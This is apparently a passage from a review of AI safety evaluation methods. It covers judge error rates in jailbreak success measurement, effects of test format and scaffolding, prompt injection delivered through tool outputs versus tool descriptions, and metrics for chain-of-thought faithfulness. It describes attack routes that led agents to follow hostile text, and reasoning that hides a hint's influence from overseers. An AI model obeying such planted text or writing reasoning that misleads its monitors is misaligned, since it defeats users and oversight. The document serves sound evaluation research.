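A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison between them, because accuracy combines false positives and false negatives. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful responses half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but their expected attack success rates (ASRs) are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. If those error rates stayed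 the same, the first system's true rate of harmful responses could rise to 73% before its expected ASR matched the second's.

### Why error rates differ between models

Some models' response styles lead judges to make errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Language models used as judges may also favour their own text.

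HarmBench found that measured ASRs fell as target models produced longer responses. Extra words at the end of a harmful answer rarely make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rates also depend on response length.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) compared two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 responses. It reports biases of up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models. The gap between the two judges varied substantially even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. This is consistent with error rates that differ between models, but the comparison does not show how much of the variation came from such differences, or which judge was wrong. Two judges with different but fixed error rates would also disagree by different amounts on models whose true attack success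 rates differ.

Safeguards can also change a judge's error rates. Some defences, such as circuit breakers, train a model to produce incoherent text when someone asks it for harmful content. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly flag responses from models with circuit breakers as harmful more often than responses from ordinary models. An evaluator who trusted the judge could underestimate the benefit of this safeguard. If the extra false positives outnumbered the harmful responses it prevented, the evaluator could conclude that it makes the model more harmful.

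### An audit against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four automated judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) against human labels. The researchers used several attacks to send 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen-3-32B. They collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted 3 or above as harmful.

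On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on the model. On responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for the larger Gemma. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much, since JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

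These errors changed which attack looked strongest. The Best-of-N attack had the highest reported ASR against Gemma-3-1B, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

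Multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision gives TPR × α, because the formula for expected ASR makes precision equal to TPR × α divided by the measured ASR. In the example of models A and B, the judge's precision is 29% for A and 82% for B. The corrected rates are 9% and 18%, which restores the right order. The correction removes false positives but does not add the harmful responses that the judge missed, so the order could still be wrong if the judge missed many more for one model than for the other.

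The audit could not measure how many harmful responses the judges missed in a normal test, because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This selection also made the judges' task unusually hard. A normal test includes many plain refusals that most judges would recognise, so overall accuracy would probably be higher. The near-chance result therefore applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had flagged.

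The precision correction may also be too severe for attacks with many attempts. Precision is measured per response, but the ASR counts requests, and a request with several flagged responses is more likely to have at least one that is truly harmful. The audit found that confidence in an attack's success rises with the number of flagged responses, and it recommends collecting several for each request instead of stopping at the first.

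Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but its breakdown into 2,370 labels from the researchers and 4,272 from hired labellers adds up to 6,642. It mentions both four and five attacks, and gives the judges' average accuracy before filtering as both 57% and 53%. It also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which swaps the percentages. The swap matters because the share of harmful responses is StrongREJECT's precision on the sample. That share is more likely to be 22%, because the paper reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm.

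Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. On responses that three judges had all misclassified, the fourth was also much less accurate than usual. A majority vote helps when judges make independent mistakes, but these judges tended to make the same ones.

### Four success rates for one experiment

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with identical wording, to Llama 2 7B Chat. It counted a request as a success if the grading method accepted at least one of the 100 responses, and compared three automated judges with an informal manual inspection.

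| Method of grading | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's written instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual inspection | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts a response as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so incoherent text can be counted as harmful. One such response in 100 attempts was enough for a request to count as a success. Even a judge that performs well on individual responses can produce a badly wrong attack success rate over N attempts (ASR@N). Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would record a success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts, even if every response were harmless.

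The 42% rests on one author's subjective judgement, so it is not a firm standard either. The manual inspection mostly agreed with Qwen3 on the cases Qwen3 had counted as successes, which is some reason to trust the lower figures more than the higher ones.

In a larger experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. It ranked first under the first two judges and last under the third. The responses from one model, Vicuna, help explain the disagreement. Of its 50 final responses, 31 just translated the request back into English, and these translations contain no refusal phrase but give no help.

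The classifier recorded no successes for an attack that uses fictional scenarios, while Qwen3 recorded a 37.3% success rate. The classifier was therefore not simply more lenient than Qwen3, and no single change to either judge's threshold would reconcile their results.

The models' overall ranking was much more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, all three judges ranked Llama 2 safest, Qwen3-8B second and Vicuna last. The order sometimes differed on individual attacks. On the PAIR attack, the classifier gave Llama 2 an ASR of 60% and Vicuna 44%, while the Qwen3 judge gave them 8% and 34%. With only 50 requests, the classifier's 16-point gap could be noise.

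### When rankings survive a change of judge

Other evidence suggests that models' rankings can be more robust than their scores. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, includes 1,000 simulations that randomly changed some of the judge's labels, at observed rates of disagreement or, in some tests, higher ones. The models' rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations from 0.933 to 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. The formula predicts this, because errors that affect every model at similar rates shrink differences without reversing them. But *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges that the simulations cannot rule out a systematic bias for or against particular models.

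Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied each version to responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. It rated DeepSeek V3's responses harmful for 13.3% of requests under one version and 37.5% under another. Most of the variation in measured harm rates came from small differences in phrasing, not from larger changes such as asking the judge to assess each claim separately.

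The order of the models changed much less. On average, two versions ordered about one of the 15 pairs of models differently. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under all 12 versions, and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. Reversals occurred between models with similar rates. One version gave GLM-5 a rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a rate of 5.8%, while another gave them 15.0% and 16.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was judging its own responses, which could have affected its position.

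Rankings held partly because a wording that made the judge stricter usually raised the rates of most models together, though by very different amounts. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 24.2 points and GPT-4.1's by 2.1. Requests about copyright were the main source of instability. Their harmful-response rate varied by up to 39.6 points between versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. People can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a copyrighted text is harmful, so some of this variation may reflect an unclear definition rather than mistakes by the judge.

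In a second experiment with three judge models, the average disagreement rose to about two pairs in 15. Zhang changed the judge model and the instructions together, so the extra disagreement cannot be attributed to the model alone. Neither experiment included human labels, so they show how often the judges disagreed but not which judge was right.

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), a Bengali benchmark, collected 15,822 responses from 18 models and had both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade all of them. Claude rated 53.6% of responses as at least partly unsafe, and Gemini rated 50.0% that way. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.981.

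The models differed greatly in safety, which makes a stable ranking easier to achieve. With Claude as judge, rates ranged from 3.9% for Llama-3.2-3B to 89.5% for Mistral-Medium-3, and only extreme differences in error rates could reverse a gap that large. The two judges could also share some errors, but on 300 human-labelled responses, Claude agreed with the two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

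A third judge, Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard 4, agreed with Claude no more often than expected by chance. It flagged only 15.4% of responses. Islam and colleagues attribute this to a stricter threshold, because Claude had rated a similar share as fully harmful, but that can't be the whole explanation. If LlamaGuard 4 had flagged only responses that Claude also considered unsafe, the two would have agreed clearly more often than chance.

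The choice between Claude and LlamaGuard 4 as the grader also reversed a conclusion about whether models are less safe when users claim to be researchers. Some of the English requests included a claim that the user was a researcher at an institution. With Claude as the grader, the claim raised the unsafe rate from 50.4% to 53.4%, and the share of fully harmful responses from 18.7% to 20.8%. But the share that LlamaGuard 4 flagged fell from 18.9% to 3.3%, so an evaluator who used only LlamaGuard 4 would have concluded that the claim makes models much safer.

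### Correcting for measured error rates

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the result, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

estimated α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model A in the invented example, the corrected rate is (0.315 − 0.25)/0.65 = 10%, and for model B it is (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20%. The correction recovers both true rates and their order.

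Evaluators have to estimate the TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this method and a confidence interval for the corrected rate. The interval needs to account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as the limited number of test requests.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by Youden's J. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a 10-point error in the estimate, so the corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the raw one. If J is zero, the measured rate contains no information about the true rate and the formula is undefined.

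A more serious failure occurs when evaluators measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every model. This saves labelling, but it works only if the judge's errors depend on whether a response is truly harmful and not on which model wrote it. Suppose evaluators combined calibration data from A and B and used an average FPR of 0.15 for both. The corrected rates would be 22% for A and 9.3% for B. The order would still be wrong, and the gap would grow from 9.5 to 12.7 points.

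*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure in simulations and in a real test. In the simulations, one model's true accuracy was 5 points higher than the other's. When the judge had a J of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, applying the same correction to both models gave a worse estimate of the difference than the raw scores did.

The real test measured accuracy, not safety, on MMLU-Pro questions. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B using two judges. On biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's with one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. On maths questions, J was more similar for the two models, and the corrections worked better.

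An alternative called PPI++ avoids shared error rates by using human labels for each model. If people find a share h of the labelled responses harmful, while the judge flags a share c of the same responses and a share t of the full test, the estimate is

h + λ(t − c),

where λ is a weight chosen to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose people find 11% of a sample harmful, the judge flags 33% of the sample and 31.5% of the full test, and λ is 0.3. The estimate is 11% − 0.3 × 1.5%, or about 10.6%. A judge that tracks the human labels poorly gets a small λ, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed much more reliable than the shared correction as the judge got worse.

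Correction formulas help little when the judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions. There might have been no failures, or the judge might have missed them all, and only independent labels could distinguish the two. The paper also warns against mixing units. An error rate measured on whole categories of failure cannot correct a count of individual turns in a conversation, just as one measured on single responses cannot correct ASR@N.

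Evaluators therefore need some human labels for every model they compare. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack, and Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. With 100 harmless responses from each of two models, evaluators would almost always detect a difference between judge false positive rates of 5% and 25%, but would usually miss one between 5% and 10%. If the judge catches 90% of harmful responses, the smaller difference could still reverse the order of two models whose true rates of harmful responses are 10% and 14%.

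## The format and setting of the test

A judge can only score the responses that a test elicits, and a model may respond differently when a question comes with a list of answers or reaches it through other software. Many widely used safety benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions sent straight to the model. In everyday use, people mostly ask open-ended questions, and many products surround the model with a *scaffold*, software that splits up tasks, passes text between several calls to the model and combines the results.

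### Missing answer options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, set out to measure whether scaffolds make models less safe. The study gave 2,617 test items to six models in four configurations, which makes 62,808 evaluations. The items tested social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tailor answers to the user's views. All but the refusal items were multiple choice. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gives these results:

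| Configuration | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.8% |
| Reasoning in steps before answering | 72.1% |
| Answer reviewed by a critic | 72.2% |
| Task split into sub-questions (map-reduce) | 65.5% |

Splitting the task lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe response for every 14 items. Truthfulness fell from 83.1% to 63.6% and the bias score also fell, but the refusal and sycophancy scores improved slightly. The lower average therefore does not by itself show that splitting a task disrupts whatever makes the model behave safely.

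In map-reduce, the model breaks a task into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. Gringras traced 1,285 calls in 450 cases and found that the lettered options reached at most 4% of the calls that answered sub-questions, while safety instructions reached all of them. Suppose a question about what happens to swallowed chewing gum lists the truth alongside some popular myths. The sub-calls would discuss digestion without access to the list, and the final call would have to turn their answers into a letter.

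To see how much this mattered, Gringras passed the options to every call and calculated

recovery = (score with options restored − score without them) / (direct score − score without them).

| Model | Direct | Split, options lost | Split, options restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 89% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 64% |
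| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 40% |

Restoring the options recovered 40–89% of the loss in these four models. Gringras did not calculate a recovery for Llama 4 Maverick because its original loss was small. Its score fell from 74.3% to 69.3% without the options, and to 66.0% with them restored. The tests used only bias and truthfulness items, 200 of them for most models. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's recovery was 20% to 58%. For most of these models, then, more than half of the apparent harm came from a mismatch between the scaffold and the test.

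Wording also affected scores. When Gringras added review steps that told models to check for bias, scores on the bias test fell by between 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Similar steps for misconceptions raised truthfulness scores, by as much as 18.7 points for Llama 4. The bias losses came entirely from items where the passage supports a definite answer. A model that abandons a correct answer on those items is counted as unsafe, so adding a bias check could worsen a model's bias score by making it too cautious.

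After a pilot, Gringras correctly predicted these effects of wording. But in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a shorter account of the project, he writes that three of his five directional predictions failed and that he had not foreseen the role of format at all. He built the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored highest, but the main conclusions held when he excluded it.

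### The same questions in open-ended form

Gringras then tested format directly. Five models answered 220 items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, each with and without map-reduce, for 4,400 evaluations. The table combines the results with and without map-reduce.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
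| Social bias (BBQ) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Within either format, splitting the task made little difference, typically less than 2 points. We would expect this if scores fell in the main study because the options were removed, since a comparison within one format holds that factor constant. But it doesn't show that splitting is harmless. If format explained everything, restoring the options should have recovered nearly all of GPT-5.2's loss, but it recovered only 40%. The comparisons were also small. With 60 bias items and five models, the standard error of a difference between two multiple-choice scores is about 3 points if the answers are independent, so the comparisons could easily miss a real effect of a few points. The paper is also inconsistent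 about its sample size, since it describes 60 to 90 items per benchmark, and five benchmarks of that size would need at least 300 items.

The gaps between formats are much larger, and they have different causes. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025), which adapts BBQ to story writing, describes the original format. Each passage is about two people from different social groups, and a question touches on a stereotype about them. The correct answer is "unknown" in ambiguous items, where the passage doesn't settle the question, and one of the two people in the rest.

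Ambiguous items produced 76% of the format gap on BBQ. Gringras argues that multiple choice suppresses the correct expression of uncertainty. The models sometimes picked a person even though "unknown" was one of the options, perhaps because a list of answers suggests that one of the substantive ones must be right. With no list, they nearly always said that the passage didn't give enough information. In a small check on ten items that had produced biased choices, Gringras required open-ended answers to name one of the people. GPT-5.2 then gave safe answers 80% of the time and DeepSeek 40%, so some of the good open-ended results depended on the models being allowed not to name anyone.

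The open-ended form also removed most of the differences between models. Their bias scores ranged from 78.3% to 86.7% on the multiple-choice form but from 97.5% to 100% on the open-ended one.

On TruthfulQA, the options show the model popular misconceptions, which may make them more tempting. On MMLU, the options help because the model only has to recognise the correct one. Some MMLU questions also make less sense without their options, and when Gringras removed the problematic items, the fall shrank from 9.2 points to 6.0.

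A lenient judge could produce similar gaps, because a language model graded the open-ended answers while a program read off the letters in multiple choice. The flat result for facts about AI is evidence against general leniency. Gringras also had GPT-5.2 regrade 200 open-ended answers. It disagreed with the original judge on 18, and the original judge was more lenient on 13 of them. Gringras concludes that a stricter judge would strengthen the finding, but lower open-ended scores would narrow the gaps on the safety tests. The change would probably be small, because 11 of the 18 disagreements concerned refusal items, which are not in the table, and only one concerned TruthfulQA.

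### Opposite movements on sycophancy

The clearest reversals between models were on sycophancy. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 avoided sycophantic answers 57.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 42.1% of the time. In open-ended form, GPT-5.2 rose only slightly, to 60.0%, while Opus rose to 75.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 70 questions asked in two configurations. At that size, each 15-point gap between the models is only around two standard errors, so the test needs to be repeated with more questions to confirm the reversal.

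A separate part of the study used 500 multiple-choice sycophancy items, each of which describes a user with particular views and then asks for an opinion. Splitting the task improved the six models' average score by 2.5 points, but individual models' scores rose or fell by much more.

| Model | Direct | Split into sub-questions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
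| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The sub-questions that the models wrote may be part of the explanation. Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions on half of the items. Opus avoided the sycophantic answer on 18.7% of those items and 46.0% of the others. Llama repeated these details half as often. Gringras found this pattern after the fact with an automated text search, so the mechanism is plausible but still needs a proper test.

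The scores are also hard to interpret. On an item with two answers, a model that ignored the user and chose at random would avoid the sycophantic answer half the time. Opus's 49.0% could therefore mean that the user's views hardly influenced it. Llama's improvement from 11% could mean that splitting the task made its answers more random, which would also move its score closer to 50%. In open-ended answers, a model can also discuss both sides without agreeing or disagreeing, and the judge often counted such answers as non-sycophantic.

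Even the rule for extracting a model's answer from its response can change a ranking. Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering. When Gringras's program took the last answer in a response instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy on one set of bias items rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, which moved it from last to third among the six models. In the sycophancy test, the program could not parse 70.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. Gemini scored 6.0% when these were counted as sycophantic and 31.2% when they were left out. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results, which they traced to how they had parsed the answers and limited their length.

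### Questions with only harmful options

In Gringras's multiple-choice tests, the model could always choose an acceptable answer. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions without one. They wrote 300 harmful requests in Chinese and English and gave them to 14 models, first as open-ended questions and then in several multiple-choice forms. All four options in these forms were harmful, so a model could behave safely only by rejecting the question. The table shows attack success rates in English for the open-ended form and for one multiple-choice form, with and without a fifth option to refuse.

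| Model | Open-ended | Harmful options only | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.7% | 21.3% | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |

DeepSeek looks safer than Gemini-2.5-Pro on open-ended questions but far less safe on multiple-choice ones. The same reversal occurred in Chinese. With 300 requests, both gaps are too large to be mostly noise.

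Chen and colleagues did not count a bare letter as a success, and they also reported a stricter rate that required concrete harmful detail. Averaged over models, the stricter rate rose from 5.0% to 51.7% in English. They also tested four models with the same question but replaced the harmful options with harmless ones. The stricter rate fell from 27–71% to 2% or less, so the multiple-choice form alone does not explain the harmful answers.

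Results can also differ between versions of the multiple-choice format. When the instructions also asked for a specific procedure, the success rate for Llama-3.1-8B on the Chinese requests dropped from 78.0% to 6.0%. An evaluator who tried only one version could conclude that multiple choice made this model much less safe or that it made hardly any difference, depending on which one they tried.

Multiple choice made models look less safe in both studies. Gringras worries that it understates how safely models behave in conversation, while Chen and colleagues worry that open-ended tests overstate how safely models behave inside software that accepts only fixed answers, such as a form or a content classifier. The tests also define safety differently. The safe response to Gringras's bias items is a correct answer, often "unknown", which is among the options, while the safe response to harmful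 requests is a refusal, which is not. Adding a refusal option brought most of the models tested back close to their open-ended rates, but Llama-3.1-8B chose it only 2% of the time.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) raises a related problem with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A high score can show that a model knows dangerous facts, but not whether it would refuse to share them in an open-ended conversation. If a developer made a model refuse more reliably without reducing its knowledge, the WMDP score might not reflect the improvement.

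### Identical text by two routes

The same test content can give different results depending on where the model encounters it. AI agents use tools such as email and banking software, and attackers can hide instructions in the text that agents read. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. They put hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description, and kept the text, the task and the rule for success the same.

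Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two routes. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one route was a poor predictor of its rank on the other. Neither route was much more dangerous overall, with average success rates of 37.5% for tool outputs and 31.5% for tool descriptions. The two models that moved furthest went in opposite directions.

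| Model | Hostile text in tool output | Hostile text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Most agent benchmarks of this kind deliver attacks through tool outputs. To measure how much risk such a benchmark misses, Sakib and colleagues took the higher of each model's two attack success rates, for tool outputs and for descriptions, and subtracted the rate for tool outputs. The mean underestimate was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the mean falls to 2.1 points. No attacks on GPT-5.4 through tool outputs succeeded, but 29.4% of those through descriptions did.

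The small median means that, for a typical model, testing only tool outputs misses little extra danger. The two routes still often gave different results, with rates more than 10 points apart in 33 of the 52 combinations of model and task area. The median does not capture all of these differences, because a model that is more vulnerable through tool outputs has an underestimate of zero by definition. GPT-4.1 is one such model, and its two rates differ by 48 points.

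Whether a safeguard appears to work can also depend on the attack route. On a smaller set of banking tasks, repeating the user's request to the agent cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, while the rate for attacks through descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. That rise could be noise, but there was no sign that the safeguard protected against attacks through descriptions. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped every attack on both routes, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

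### Faulty metrics and properties that depend on context

When two formats disagree, one of them may be a poor measure of the property, or the property itself may differ between settings. To decide which, an evaluator has to specify where the model will be used. If multiple-choice bias scores are supposed to predict a model's answers in conversation, Gringras's results suggest that the scores are biased estimates. The same scores could be good estimates for a model that sorts job applications into fixed categories. Even the 7.3-point fall from splitting tasks is real for a product that splits multiple-choice tasks and loses the options, because its users would get the wrong answers.

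The results for hostile text fit the second reading better, because attackers can use both routes. The results were also somewhat consistent across task areas. When Sakib and colleagues used three task areas to predict which route would be riskier for a model in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 59.6% to 92.3%). If the differences between routes were only noise, the predictions should have been right about 50% of the time.

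However, evaluators can use context to excuse a bad metric. If they treat every format as measuring its own property, no disagreement between formats could show that a metric is wrong. They can guard against this by naming the intended setting before they see the results, then checking the test against a sample of behaviour from that setting.

The two readings call for different responses. A faulty metric needs repair or replacement, and averaging its score with a better one would only preserve some of the error. For a property that depends on context, each score is worth keeping, and the evaluator has to decide how much each setting matters. A company that writes all its own tool descriptions, for example, can ignore attacks through them and would prefer Gemini-3-Flash to GPT-4.1. If outsiders can supply tools, some attacks will arrive through descriptions. The two models have equal expected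 success rates when the share of attacks that do so, q, satisfies

8.8(1 − q) + 74.6q = 54.9(1 − q) + 6.8q,

which gives a q of about 40%. Above that share, GPT-4.1 is the safer choice. But attackers who know which model they face can pick the route that works best, and against them the higher of each model's two rates is the relevant one. That also favours GPT-4.1, at 54.9% against 74.6%.

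## Measuring whether written reasoning is faithful

Developers oversee language models partly by reading their chains of thought for signs of cheating or dangerous plans. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the behaviour. Baker and colleagues' experiment showed that training can break that link, and Anthropic points out that nothing in particular forces a chain of thought to match the real process. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes a model's answer but the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint's influence.

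Developers would therefore like to know which models reason faithfully and whether faithfulness declines as models grow. Both answers have depended on the metric.

### Whether reasoning changes the answer

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning and recorded whether its answer changed. They cut the reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with dots or inserted a mistake. If a model gives the same answer after reading only half of its reasoning, it may have settled on the answer first and written the rest to justify it, which they call post-hoc reasoning. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions.

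To compare models of different sizes, they used a simpler measure:

unfaithfulness = (questions with the same answer with and without a chain of thought) / (all questions).

Lanham and colleagues tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) on eight multiple-choice tests. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven tests, and more often than every other size on six. Unfaithfulness therefore fell and then rose as model size increased. They suggested that small models cannot use a chain of thought, while large ones often don't need it. They concluded that a less capable model may be the better choice when faithful reasoning is important.

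They also warned that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. They noted that reasoning can change the answer and still be unfaithful, and that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. For example, someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 = 56 can still correctly explain why it is true.

A more basic problem is that two correct answers to the same question always match, so high accuracy both with and without reasoning guarantees a high unfaithfulness score. If a model is right on a share a of questions without reasoning and a share b with it, it must be right both times on at least a + b − 1 of them. Llama 2 70B got 92.4% of one set of easy science questions right without reasoning and 91.8% with it, so its unfaithfulness score had to be at least 84%, however it reasoned. The measured score was 91.9%.

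### Separating faithfulness from accuracy

Those Llama figures come from *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024), which repeated the experiment with three families of open models. The smallest models scored high on unfaithfulness for a different reason. One of them, Pythia DPO 70M, scored 100% without a chain of thought on a truthfulness test in which the correct option was always A. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, it scored 26%. The model almost always picked the same letter, so a chain of thought could hardly change its answer.

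To correct for this habit, they shuffled the options of each question and asked the model again, both times without a chain of thought. If N is the share of questions on which it picks the same letter both times, then

normalised unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / N.

Three hypothetical models show what this does on questions with four options.

| Model | Unfaithfulness | N | Normalised unfaithfulness |
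|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Picks a letter at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always knows the answer | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The always-correct model has an N of 25% because a random shuffle leaves the correct option in the same place a quarter of the time. Since N cannot exceed 1, the correction never lowers a score, so small models end up with low unfaithfulness only relative to capable ones.

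The Pythia models, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters, mostly resemble the first two rows. Their original scores formed a V with its lowest point at about 1 billion parameters, and normalisation nearly flattened it. Llama 2's unfaithfulness rose with size both before and after normalisation. On harder science questions, for instance, it rose from 67% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 76% for the 70-billion one before normalisation.

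After normalisation, the scores also correlated strongly with accuracy. In a linear fit across all the models and tests, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original scores and 74% of the variation in the normalised ones. The correlation was weak in the original scores because the weakest and strongest models both scored high. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful, and see the correlation as a reason to distrust the metric. The last row of the table supports their view, since a model that always knows the answer gets the worst possible score whatever it writes. The trend that remained for Llama 2 after normalisation is therefore weak evidence that larger models reason less faithfully, because the larger models were also more accurate.

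*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) avoids the problem by studying only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. It identifies concepts that are active inside the model both when the model answers directly and when it reasons, removes them from the computation of the direct answer, and measures how much the answer's probability falls. A large fall suggests that the concepts in the reasoning support the answer. Lanham and colleagues' measure would count all of these cases as unfaithful.

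Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, applied the same measure to four recent models on 100 school maths problems, counting a chain of thought as faithful if the model gave a different answer without it. When Claude Opus 4.5 produced five chains of thought per problem instead of one and took a majority vote, its faithfulness rose from 0.270 to 0.891 while its accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%. But the faithfulness score is an average over individual chains, and the model generates each chain in the same way however many there are, so producing more of them should barely change the average. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with 100 problems, so the two runs may have covered different problems. The rise in faithfulness probably reflects a difference between the runs rather than better reasoning.

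### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Another approach gives the model a hint and checks whether its reasoning mentions using it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, asked 12 open-weight models 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used three classifiers to label whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint.

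| Classifier | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 97.5% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| Keyword patterns, then a panel of three language models | 98.9% | 71.9% | 82.6% |
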